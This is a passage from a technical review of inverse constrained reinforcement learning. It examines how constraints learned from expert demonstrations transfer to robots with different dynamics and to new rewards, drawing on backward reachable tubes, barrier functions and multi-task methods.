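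A maximum causal entropy model maximises the randomness of the agent's choices, which is called causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ordinary entropy of a trajectory is the sum of causal entropy and the randomness of the environment's transitions. Including the randomness of the transitions would reward an agent for seeking out unpredictable places, a fault that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes as "bonus entropy". For example, a cell that throws the agent into one of four neighbours at random would add ln 4, or about 1.4, to the objective, so an agent that loses 1 point per step would make a detour to reach it.

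According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, McPherson and colleagues brought causal entropy to constraint inference in 2021. Their method also handles random transitions by allowing an action only if its chance of landing in each forbidden state is below a threshold. The method estimates this threshold too. With a threshold of 5%, for example, an action with a 10% chance of slipping into a forbidden cell would be forbidden.

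### Testing the causal correction

McPherson and colleagues' method works only in small environments because its running time grows with the cube of the number of states. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to continuous robot control. The learner is trained to earn reward and keep its choices random without showing any feature of behaviour much more often than the expert does. A neural network computes the features, and each step's cost is a weighted sum of them. A feature's weight increases when the learner shows it more often than the expert.

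One test of the method used a gridworld where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its action. As the probability of this rose, the method earned slightly less reward and had slightly more violations. MECL and VICRL, which use the ordinary maximum-entropy model, did well with little randomness but failed as it increased. The theory predicts this, since the method's entropy and the ordinary kind are the same when transitions are deterministic.

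GACL had the highest reward in this grid and also the most violations. The scoring may partly explain its high reward. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the evaluation stops a run at the first violation, so an agent that quickly enters a forbidden cell loses fewer points than one that takes a longer path.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret. Baert and colleagues' method did much better than the others on the driving tasks, which they attribute to the randomness of traffic. But it also did better on Half-Cheetah, Walker and the Pendulum, where transitions are deterministic and causal entropy can't be the reason. Other design choices clearly mattered. On Swimmer, reducing the entropy weight from 0.0001 to 0.00001 raised the share of violating steps from 0.2% to 33%, and removing a stage that pre-trains the feature network raised it to 22%. The gridworld is therefore better evidence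 for the causal correction than the driving tasks.

### From an Ant to a damaged Ant and a Point robot

New dynamics can cause violations even if the agent knows the true constraint. Sun, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* that a policy that is safe in training may easily violate the constraint in a real environment that differs from the training model. A test of a learned constraint should therefore keep the constraint fixed and train a new policy in the target environment instead of reusing the old one.

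Anwar and colleagues ran such a test in 2021. They took the constraint learned on Ant, where the true limit is x ≥ −3, and used it to train two other robots:

- Ant-Broken is the same robot with two of its four legs disabled. The simulator sets the torque on those legs to zero.
- Point is a much simpler robot with a different reward, which encourages it to move anticlockwise around a circle 10 units from the origin. The limit closes off about 40% of that circle.

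Only the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method led to expert-level results. Robots trained with the constraints from the two baselines, which later became the benchmark's BC2L and GACL, had no violations but earned less reward than an agent trained without any constraint. That agent earned more even though its episodes ended as soon as it crossed the line, so the baselines' constraints must have forbidden much useful behaviour.

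GACL had matched Anwar and colleagues' method on the original Ant, so testing on that robot alone would not have revealed the difference between the two constraints. Similarly, the policy scores in the 7-by-7 grids did not reveal constraints that were too large.

A learned constraint can be transferred to another robot only if that robot has the inputs the constraint uses. The damaged Ant has the same state and action variables as the healthy one, so the constraint network could use all of them. Point has no legs, so Anwar and colleagues repeated the Ant experiment with a network that received only the robot's x and y coordinates. This made the problem much easier, because the learner no longer had to discover that the constraint concerned position rather than, say, a joint angle.

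Baert and colleagues repeated both transfers with ten seeds instead of five. Their constraint did slightly better than the one from Anwar and colleagues' method, and both did far better than those from GACL and VICRL. VICRL did poorly even though it had the highest reward of the benchmark's baselines on the original Ant. GACL's constraint led to many more violations than the causal method's, although it had led to none in 2021. GACL's errors therefore don't seem to go consistently in one direction.

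These experiments are encouraging, but a fixed line on the floor is a favourable case. The experiments don't test a constraint whose safe boundary moves when the robot becomes faster, heavier or slower to stop.

### How braking distance enters a learned constraint

Suppose a car must not hit a wall. At speed v with brakes that slow it by a, it needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s, a car with weak brakes of 2 m/s² needs 25 m, and a car with strong brakes of 10 m/s² needs 5 m.

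An expert driving the weak car is never within 25 m of the wall at 10 m/s, because it could not stop in time. A learner that sees only the demonstrations may conclude that being 20 m from the wall at that speed is forbidden. This conclusion is as useful to the weak car as knowing about the wall, but it is wrong for the strong car, which could drive another 15 m before braking.

A strong car that obeys the weak car's constraint must start braking 20 m too early. It must then brake as gently as the weak car all the way to the wall, so the last 25 m take 5 seconds instead of 3. If it starts 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, no policy can satisfy the transferred constraint, although the car could stop with 10 m to spare.

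A constraint learned from the strong car is too loose for the weak one. It allows the weak car to be moving at 10 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall, although it can no longer stop in time. If the weak car starts braking only when it reaches the forbidden region, 5 m from the wall, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

A planner that looks far enough ahead avoids this. It predicts that the weak car would later be forced into the forbidden region, so it starts braking at 25 m. Stopping takes 5 seconds, or 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, so checking only the next few steps isn't enough. Discounting can also reduce the weight of a future violation too much. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 50 steps away counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one.

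### The backward-reachable-tube theorem

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. They distinguish the failure set, where the robot has already broken the constraint, from the backward reachable tube, which contains every state from which it can no longer avoid breaking it. In the braking example, the failure set is the wall, and the tube also includes every combination of speed and distance at which the car can't stop in time.

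Their lemma states that an expert has exactly the same best policies whether it has to avoid the failure set or the whole tube. The proof has two steps:

1. A policy that never enters the failure set can't enter the tube either, since entering the tube would lead to failure.
2. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set.

The two rules allow the same policies, so the same policies are best under both. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which rule the expert followed. The same argument applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies within the tube.

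The theorem explains why a learner would recover the tube rather than one of those smaller sets. It considers a learner that starts with no constraint, trains a policy, and then trains a classifier to tell the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state a cost of

$$\hat c_1(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ is how often each agent visits the state. If the learner visits a state 20 times as often as the expert, the cost is about 3. If the expert never visits a state that the learner does visit, the cost is infinite. Under the theorem's assumptions, the states with infinite cost are exactly the tube, and the learner finds them in a single round.

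The result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner solves each optimisation problem exactly, and the classifier can represent any function.
- The expert maximises reward plus causal entropy, so its choices are random enough to take it to every state outside the tube.
- The unconstrained learner also visits every state.

Real experts rarely explore so widely, and a learner would also forbid the safe states they miss. Demonstrations of many tasks help because different starts and goals lead the expert through different states. The theorem still holds for many tasks if they share states, dynamics and constraint, and the expert's trajectories together cover everything outside the tube.

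Even across many tasks, the expert never enters a safe area that the robot can reach only by passing through a forbidden one. In the earlier Half-Cheetah example, the region beyond the forbidden strip is such an area, so the classifier would forbid it although it lies outside the tube.

The proof also assumes that disturbances such as wind always push the robot in the worst direction. With random gusts, an expert might enter the tube and escape by luck, which would make part of the tube look safe.

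The classifier in the theorem has no penalty for forbidding too much, so methods that add one may forbid less than the full tube. But such penalties had little effect on the benchmark's grids.

### The Dubins-car experiment

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a version of the Dubins car, a simple vehicle model whose state is its position and heading. The car has to drive from a start to a goal without hitting a circular obstacle of radius 1. It moves forward at 0.6 by default. The controller can raise or lower its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 each in the agile version and 0.7 each in the sluggish version. Disturbances can push either version by up to 0.6 along each axis.

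The agile car, facing the obstacle, can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest disturbance can push it forward (about 0.85, if it acts along both axes at once). The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance can push it into the obstacle from some distance away.

The researchers trained an expert for each task with full knowledge of the obstacle, collected about 200 demonstrations per car with varied starts and goals, and then inferred a constraint for each car. For comparison, they computed the true tubes with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing whether a robot can stay safe under the worst disturbance if it acts as safely as possible. This required dividing the state space into 8 million cells, which is feasible with three state variables but not with the Ant's 113.

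The true backward reachable tube and the learned constraint were both larger for the sluggish car. For the agile car, the tube nearly matched the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set because they mostly used agile systems.

The learned constraint only approximately matched the true tube. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the demonstrations, which they limited to about 200 tasks because each task requires training a policy in every round. They also had to choose a cut-off for forbidden states, because their network's costs range from −1 to 1 and so can't be infinite. They counted a state as forbidden if its cost was above 0.6.

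The paper also reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 over three seeds, but according to the caption, these metrics compare the result with the true failure set rather than the tube. The main evidence that the learner recovered the tube is therefore that the plotted shapes look similar.

### Which transfers are safe

Qadri and colleagues use these results to analyse what happens when a constraint is transferred to a car with different controls. Their analysis is mathematical, and they didn't train new policies under the transferred constraints.

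If the source robot is so agile that its tube equals the failure set, the constraint transfers well to any less agile robot, because by the lemma, avoiding the failure set leads to the same best policies as avoiding the new robot's own tube. If the source robot is less agile than the target, the target has to avoid states that are safe for it, as when the strong car brakes 20 m too early.

They also expect overcaution when a constraint moves from a moderately agile robot to a sluggish one. A perfect planner would lose nothing, however, if the sluggish robot's controls are a subset of the other robot's, as they are when the two differ only in how strongly they can steer and change speed. Any state from which the more agile robot can't avoid failure is then also one from which the sluggish robot can't, so the source tube lies inside the target's. From any state outside its own tube, the sluggish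 robot can stay outside it for good, and so it never has to enter the smaller source tube. In the braking example, the weak car still starts to brake at exactly 25 m.

Suppose one robot brakes well but turns badly, and another turns well but brakes badly. Neither robot's controls include the other's, so each can stay safe from some states where the other could not avoid failure. A constraint learned from either robot could therefore be too strict for the other in some states and too lenient in others.

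The choice of inputs also affects transfer. The weak car passes through the point 20 m from the wall too, only more slowly. A learner that received position but not speed would have to allow this point because the expert uses it. Its constraint would lie close to the wall and transfer better, but the planner would have to handle all the lookahead. The same applies to the Point experiment, where the constraint network received only x and y. Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, provided the target robot can match the expert's behaviour on those features.

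### Using the tube on the same robot

A backward reachable tube is useful if the robot stays the same, because the agent gets a warning while it can still act. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, October 2025) uses such a tube to build a safety filter, which changes a controller's action only when that action would be dangerous.

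The filter relies on a control barrier function B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment it picks the action closest to the controller's choice that satisfies

$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha(B(x))\ge 0,$$

where x is the state, u the action, $\dot B$ the rate at which B changes, and α an increasing function that is zero at zero. If α(B) = B and B is 0.5, then B may fall by at most 0.5 per second. The limit tightens as B approaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe state never leaves the safe region. The filter has to check only the present moment, because B already contains the necessary foresight.

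Yang and Sibai first learn a constraint from demonstrations, then use it to label simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, and train B on those labels. They compared the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels:

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Reached goal, learned labels | Reached goal, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point that can stop instantly | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
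| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Dubins car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked nearly as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car but much worse on the quadrotor, which has the most complicated dynamics. Part of that gap came from a shortcut in training. Removing the shortcut lowered the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3% and raised its success rate to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer.

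The point robot is a useful check on the theory because it can stop at once, which makes its tube the same as its failure set. The learned constraint correctly included the obstacle. It also included areas far from the obstacle that the demonstrations didn't cover, as expected when the expert doesn't visit every safe state.

The method requires the robot's dynamics to be known, and its performance was highly sensitive to the cut-off between safe and unsafe labels. Yang and Sibai used cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.6 for different tasks. They suggest choosing one by testing several values on validation data, but measuring collisions requires a known failure set. They also trained and tested each filter on the same dynamics. A new robot would need a new barrier function, because the old one reflects how quickly the old robot could stop or turn.

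### Preparing for dynamics that the learner gets wrong

Sometimes the learner's simulator doesn't accurately model the real robot's dynamics. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification*, show that this mismatch can make the inferred constraint unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their method, AR-ICRL, treats possible errors in the dynamics as an opponent in a game. The agent learns a policy that stays safe despite the opponent's interference, and the method then adjusts the constraint so that the policy matches the expert's demonstrations.

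Xu and Liu tested AR-ICRL in discrete and continuous environments, including Blocked Half-Cheetah, Blocked Ant and Crippled Walker. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the tests used fully random, partially random and adversarial noise, and AR-ICRL outperformed other methods under all three.

Adversarial noise is a much harder test than the Gaussian noise used in 2023. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 shifts a robot's position at each step. Over 100 steps, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the robot typically ends up about 1 unit from where it should be. An adversary that shifts it by 0.1 in the same direction at every step would move it 10 units. A real change in dynamics is often more like the adversary, because a fault such as weak brakes causes errors in the same direction every time.

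A robust policy can be more cautious than necessary. If a designer allows for any braking rate between 2 and 10 m/s², a policy that is safe in the worst case has to leave 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, even in a car that needs only 5 m. A designer who expects only small errors should therefore give the opponent little power. Training against an opponent also doesn't separate the wall from the braking distance, so it can't by itself produce a constraint that suits every car.

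### Intersecting constraints from several robots

Qadri and colleagues propose a way to recover the failure set itself. Experts would demonstrate the same task on robots with different dynamics, and the learner would infer one constraint from each robot's demonstrations. It would then forbid only the states that all of these constraints forbid, by taking the lowest of the learned costs. The failure set belongs to every robot's tube, so it would remain forbidden, while a state that is dangerous for only some of the robots would not. They leave testing this idea to future work.

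In the braking example, at 10 m/s, the weak car's constraint forbids everything within 25 m and the strong car's forbids everything within 5 m. Their intersection forbids everything within 5 m, which is closer to the truth than the weak car's constraint but no better than the strong car's alone. Combining robots would help more if they had different strengths, such as good brakes and good steering, because each could rule out some of the other's false bans.

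The intersection also makes some errors worse. Suppose five learned constraints each miss a different, random 5% of an obstacle. A state stays forbidden only if all five forbid it, so the intersection misses about 23% of the obstacle. But if each constraint wrongly forbids a random 20% of the safe states, the intersection forbids only 0.03% of them. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because all the experts may avoid the same unrewarding places. The method therefore suits learners that over-constrain, as most did on the benchmark's grids, but each constraint must cover the obstacle almost completely.

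Once the learner has the failure set, it still has to account for the new robot's dynamics. It can compute the new robot's backward reachable tube directly if the state has few dimensions, or train a policy with a long enough horizon.

Half-Cheetah would be a convenient environment for testing the proposal. A designer could record experts with motors at 50%, 100% and 150% of normal strength, infer a constraint from each, and train a policy for every version of the robot under every constraint. The designer could also try the intersection of the three as a fourth constraint. Training each version with the true limit at −3 would separate any loss caused by the constraint from any caused by the robot's reduced strength. If the tube result holds for this robot, the learned boundary should lie further from −3 when the cheetah runs towards it faster, and further still when its motors are weak.

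## Testing a learned constraint under a new reward

In the 3-by-3 grid, the expert walks from (1,1) to (3,1) through the middle row because the true constraint forbids (2,1). Suppose a learner also forbids (2,3), a harmless cell in the top row. On the original task, its agent takes the same four steps as the expert and gets a perfect score. If the designer then moves the goal to (2,3), three steps from the start, the agent can't reach it.

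The opposite error is just as hard to detect. If the designer had forbidden both (2,1) and (2,3), a learner that prefers small constraints would still find only (2,1) and again get a perfect score. But if its agent had to go from (1,3) to (3,3), it would walk through (2,3).

| Task | (2,3) is allowed, but the learner forbids it | (2,3) is forbidden, but the learner allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (1,1) to (3,1) | 4 steps, the best possible | 4 steps, the best possible |
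| (1,1) to (2,3) | Can't reach the goal, though 3 steps would do | Not a fair test, because the goal itself is forbidden |
| (1,3) to (3,3) | 4 steps, though 2 would do | 2 steps and a violation; the best safe route takes 4 |

The last task exposes both errors, one as wasted steps and the other as a violation.

These tests change the reward, and sometimes the starting point, but keep the true constraint and the dynamics. With the dynamics fixed, the failure set and the backward reachable tube described in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* allow the same policies under any reward, so it doesn't matter which one the learner has recovered. The earlier transfer from Ant to Point changed the robot as well as the reward, so it can't separate the two effects.

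### Learning a cost or correcting the reward

A new reward can also cause violations without sending the agent anywhere new, if the learner has inferred a penalty instead of a constraint. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue et al., 2025) compares a learner that infers a cost and applies it as a constraint with one that infers a correction, Δr, and adds it to the known reward. Hugessen et al. (2024) proposed the second approach, which did as well as MECL or better on the original robot tasks.

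The correction also has the lower bound on the number of samples needed:

$$n_{\text{correction}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad n_{\text{cost}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\kappa^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, ε is the acceptable error, and the tilde hides logarithmic terms. Both bounds assume that the learner can sample any state-action pair and see what the expert would do in any state. Ignoring constant factors, they differ by the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² mentioned earlier, which is 100 when γ is 0.9.

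The constants can matter even more, because κ grows as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks. If rewards and costs go up to 1, γ is 0.9 and that advantage is 0.1, then κ is about 61 and the second bound is about 93,000 times the first. The gap was far smaller in the paper's gridworlds, where both learners converged within 25 to 50 rounds of sampling, though the correction learner converged sooner.

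### How a larger reward cancels a correction

The paper includes a worked example on a grid two cells wide and five high. The agent starts at the bottom left, the goal is at the top left, and the cell halfway up the left column is forbidden. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, and γ is 0.7. From the cell just below the forbidden one, the agent can go straight up through it or step right and walk around it.

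Without a correction, going up is worth 4.9 and going around is worth 2.4. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell makes the detour better, so the agent copies the expert. The researchers then doubled the goal's reward and made movement less reliable in four cells:

| Choice | Goal worth 10 | Goal worth 20, less reliable movement |
|---|---|---|
| Up, through the forbidden cell | 4.9 − 3 = 1.9 | 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 |
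| Right, around it | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The agent now goes through the forbidden cell. This can happen without the change in movement, because by the same arithmetic, the correction fails once the goal is worth more than about 12 points.

In the original environment, the corrected value of the expert's action exceeds that of the forbidden action by some margin, which is 0.5 in the example. Under the general theorem, the agent breaks the constraint in the new environment if the forbidden action's value increases by at least this margin more than the expert's does, and also overtakes the value of every other action. In the example, going up gains 4.9 and going around gains 1.6, so the difference of 3.3 exceeds the margin.

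With a larger correction of −100 on the forbidden cell, the agent would not break the constraint until the goal was worth about 400 points. But −3 and −100 fit the expert's behaviour equally well, so the demonstrations don't favour the safer value.

### When a transferred cost stays safe

A cost used as a hard constraint doesn't have this weakness, because it rules out the step however much reward would follow. The researchers prove that a transferred cost, if estimated accurately enough, keeps the agent away from every state-action pair where taking the action earns more than following each task's expert, in both the original task and the new one.

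The proof therefore covers only constraints that the original task already tested. In the grid where both (2,1) and (2,3) are forbidden, an agent at (1,3) heading for the original goal at (3,1) needs four steps whether or not it goes through (2,3). Entering (2,3) earns no extra reward, so the first condition fails and the guarantee doesn't apply when the goal moves to (3,3).

For soft constraints, the guarantee also requires that the dynamics stay the same and that every policy that was optimal in the original task is still optimal in the new one. The second condition excludes most cases in which anyone would want to transfer a constraint. A transferred cost still has an advantage over a correction, because changing the reward doesn't change how much cost a given policy incurs.

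Hugessen and colleagues dispute that their method makes constraints any less transferable. They point out that the function it learns differs from an ordinary learned cost only by a constant factor, so a user can remove it from the reward and apply it as a constraint, with a new Lagrange multiplier for the new task. In the two-column example, the correction of −3 becomes a cost of 3. If the goal is worth 20 and movement is reliable, the multiplier has to rise to about 1.7 before the agent takes the detour, and ordinary constrained training would find that value.

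This is a good answer to the example, which shows the danger of a fixed penalty more than a fault in how the penalty was learned. However, the conversion needs a cost function that is zero on every permitted step, because under a limit of zero even a stray cost of 0.01 bans the step. Hugessen and colleagues' squared penalty wouldn't remove such a cost from a step the expert never takes. Their main experiments don't include a transfer test.

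### What guarantees a good reward

Safety alone is easy to transfer, since a constraint that forbids everything outside the demonstrations would be safe too. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore also gives a condition under which the transferred cost is nearly optimal. The reward shortfall, counting penalties and a bonus for randomness, is at most

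$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{d_1^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}}{2},\ \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\right\}.$$

The distance $d_1$ measures how far the learned cost is from the true one, ignoring differences that can't affect behaviour. The angle $\theta_{\max}$ measures how much the dynamics have changed, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the shortfall under the new reward with the old dynamics. The other two symbols are constants of the problem. The theorem also assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that every policy visits every permitted state with at least a minimum frequency.

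This is informative when the dynamics change, but it adds nothing when only the reward changes. In that case the angle is zero and the only remaining term is $\varepsilon_1$, which is the shortfall the user wants to know, so the user still has to measure it by experiment.

### The gridworld and Half-Cheetah comparisons

The tests of both approaches use four 7-by-7 grids and three random seeds. Only the target cell gives a reward, and γ is 0.7. In the source environments, the target is worth 1 point and 5% of moves are random. In the new environments, the target is worth 2, 7, 7 and 15 points and 10% of moves are random.

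In all four new environments, the agent with the transferred correction broke the constraint. With the transferred cost, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's. The learned corrections subtracted at most about half a point from the reward, which was enough when the target was worth 1 point but far too little when it was worth 15.

These tests changed the reward and the noise together. A separate test on the first grid, with a soft limit of 0.015, changed only the reward:

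| Target worth | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred correction | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Transferred cost | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

This is the paper's clearest evidence that a larger reward can cancel a correction, but it is a very easy test for the cost. When only one cell gives a reward, multiplying that reward scales the value of every route equally, so the best permitted policy stays the same. A cost that worked in the original task should work again, even if it forbids half the map unnecessarily. The goal doesn't move in any of the four grids, so the experiments don't test either of the errors in the 3-by-3 example.

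On Blocked Half-Cheetah, the researchers compared Anwar and colleagues' method with IRL-Base, the simpler version of Hugessen and colleagues' method. To create the new environment, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every observation. IRL-Base reached zero violations sooner in the source environment but failed to stay safe in the new one, where the cost learned by Anwar and colleagues' method did better. The noise may explain much of this difference, because a 10% increase in reward is small and noise of 0.1 hurt performance in the benchmark's tests.

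### Learning one constraint from several tasks

A better way to prepare for new rewards is to collect demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. In the 3-by-3 grid, one extra task is enough. An expert going from (1,3) to (3,3) walks along the top row if (2,3) is allowed and takes a detour through the middle row if it isn't. Together with the original demonstrations, either route shows which of the nine cells are allowed.

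Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turn this into an algorithm. Their example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates whether it is making toast or cleaning up. For K tasks with known rewards $r^1,\dots,r^K$, the learner solves

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi^{1},\dots,\pi^{K}}\ \max_{\lambda^{1},\dots,\lambda^{K}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\lambda^k\big(C(\pi^k)-C(\pi_E^k)\big)-\big(R^k(\pi^k)-R^k(\pi_E^k)\big)\Big].$$

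Here $R^k$ is a policy's expected total reward in task k, C is its expected total cost, and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert's policy for that task. All tasks share the cost c, but each has its own policy and its own multiplier. Training works like this:

1. Keep only the cost functions under which every task's expert is safe.
2. For each task, train a policy that maximises that task's reward under the current cost.
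3. Update the shared cost so that it is higher where the learners go and lower where the experts go, using data from all the tasks.

With a single task, step 3 can raise the cost of every state the expert doesn't visit. Using several tasks limits this, because a state's cost stays low if any expert visits it often enough.

The first of Kim and colleagues' two guarantees is that the learner can identify the true cost exactly, up to scale, if it sees as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. Each expert must be optimal and held back by the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. The 3-by-3 grid has 36 state-action pairs, so this would take 36 experts. Two tasks were enough above because the learner only had to decide whether each cell was forbidden. The theorem is about recovering a numerical cost for every state-action pair, with no assumptions about the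 constraint's shape. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too strong a goal.

Their second guarantee concerns average performance on new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. The number of tasks needed is on the order of

$$K\ \gtrsim\ \log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal F_c|}{\delta}\right)\frac{(2T)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal F_c|$ is the number of candidate cost functions, T is the length of an episode, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of failure. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. With δ at 5%, going from a thousand candidates to a million takes only about 70% more. The guarantee doesn't extend to a task of a new kind, such as one that sends a kitchen robot into the garage.

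### The ant and maze experiments

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks in which a simulated ant had to stay below a speed of 0.75 or on one side of a sloping line. They specified in advance which inputs mattered and that the constraint was linear. After ten rounds, the learner's error in the constraint, averaged over three seeds, was 0.006 for speed and 0.000 for position. An earlier method by Chou and colleagues, which Kim's group had to adapt for such long tasks, had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. When Kim's group added noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact constraint, but its policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

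The multi-task experiment used a maze in which the ant can walk through walls but incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside one. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal in the rightmost column. After a single round, the learner's policies matched the experts' reward and violations on all ten tasks, and after more rounds the learned constraint roughly matched the maze's walls. A network trained on only one task added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks.

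Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate constraints, one per task, and combined them by taking the average or the maximum. Neither worked, which isn't surprising because each constraint tends to forbid whatever its own expert had no reason to visit. If only one expert uses a corridor, the other nine constraints would tend to forbid it. They don't report the minimum, which would forbid only what all ten constraints forbid and would be a fairer baseline.

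The maze experiment is good evidence that demonstrations of several tasks reveal more about the constraint than demonstrations of one. But it doesn't test the learned constraint on a new reward, because the learner received demonstrations of all ten tasks. The learned walls also appear only as pictures, without a precision or recall score. A simple extension would be to train on seven goals and test on the other three.

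Using experts with different preferences is a weaker substitute for using experts with different goals. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, one expert prefers grass and the other prefers rock, but both walk from the top left of a 6-by-6 grid to the bottom right. From ten demonstrations of each, the method found the forbidden water cells, but it also marked as forbidden several harmless cells that neither expert had any reason to visit.

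### Staying within what experts have shown

Both methods above depend on knowing or modelling the rewards. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid this by describing safe behaviour directly. Their method, CoCoRL, summarises each demonstrated policy as a list of expected feature totals, f(π), such as energy used or time spent close to other cars. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. If k demonstrated policies are all safe, then so is any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs:

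$$f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i f(\pi_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1.$$

The proof takes one line, because the cost of an average is the average of the costs, each of which is within the limit. The learner doesn't need to know the experts' rewards, the weights in the cost function or the limit. The experts must be safe but needn't be optimal.

The method is cautious by design. Suppose one safe policy uses 2 units of energy and spends 6 seconds close to other cars, while another uses 6 units and spends 2 seconds. The safe set then includes a policy with 4 of each but excludes one with 3 of each, even though the excluded policy would be safe under any rule that limits these quantities from above. The method doesn't assume that less is better, because the true rule might require a minimum.

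Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only repeat what the experts did and may do very badly on a new task. This objection holds when the features count visits to individual states. In the 3-by-3 grid, a learner that had seen only the original task would have no safe way to reach (2,3). With broader features such as speed and distance, the agent can take a new route if its totals stay within the demonstrated range. Lindner and colleagues tested the method on gridworlds with new goals, using 100 seeds, and in a driving simulation where the demonstrations showed turns and the new task was to drive straight ahead. The learned constraints transferred safely. However, the car in the driving test could fall back on standing still, so the results should be judged on reward as well as violations.

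Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single penalty cannot always explain several tasks at once. Suppose a soft constraint allows a cost of 1 per run. In one task, each unit of cost brings 2 points of extra reward, and in another it brings 10. A penalty of 5 per unit stops the first agent from incurring any cost but fails to restrain the second. No fixed penalty makes both agents incur a cost of exactly 1. The game of Kim and colleagues avoids this problem by giving each task its own multiplier, which is another reason to transfer a cost as a constraint.

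### Splitting a reward into task and constraint

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* lets the user choose the features the reward may depend on, such as the distance to the goal, without supplying the reward itself. The method, TCL, learns a total reward from the demonstrations and splits it into a task reward and a remainder. It picks the task reward that by itself comes closest to producing the expert's behaviour, so that the remainder contains only what the task can't explain.

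For a new task, TCL turns the remainder into a cost, adds a new task reward and trains a policy with a new multiplier. It limits the cost of each step to the highest cost of any step in the demonstrations. This is essentially the conversion that Hugessen and colleagues recommend, and the TCL researchers tested it. The limit is fragile, though, because one bad step in the demonstrations would loosen the constraint everywhere.

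Jang and colleagues used three simulated tasks, each with 32 demonstrations. In the main task, a tray had to carry an object to a goal without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. They tested the learned constraint in 6,000 new environments, half with random starts and goals, using three kinds of object. Their method, TCL, succeeded in up to 89.1% of runs and led the next best method, by Anwar and colleagues, by up to 72%. In the other two tasks, following a wall and wiping a surface, TCL had the lowest violation rate when tested on 100 new curves per task.

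With the original object and familiar goals, several of the older methods did about as well as TCL. Their success rates collapsed when the object changed, but changing the object alters the dynamics more than the reward. A test in a simple reaching task is more relevant to a new reward. The researchers measured the correlation between each learned constraint and the true task reward. It was close to zero for TCL but high for the other methods, so their constraints still contained part of the old task and would pull an agent with a new goal towards the old one. Any benchmark with a known reward can include this check, which needs no further training.

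### A protocol with held-out rewards

A designer can build a proper test from existing environments. The designer gives the learner one set of rewards and holds back another. After learning, the designer freezes the constraint, including its cut-off, so that nobody can tune it to the new tasks.

The held-out rewards should push the agent towards places that the demonstrations say little about. A histogram of the expert's positions shows where those are. Three kinds of reward are useful:

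- A goal in a permitted area that the expert rarely visited. An overly strict constraint makes the agent lose reward or miss the goal.
- A goal whose quickest route crosses a forbidden area that the original task gave no reason to enter. An overly loose constraint leads to violations.
- The original reward multiplied by 1.5, 2 and 10, which reveals whether the learned function works only as a penalty of a certain size.

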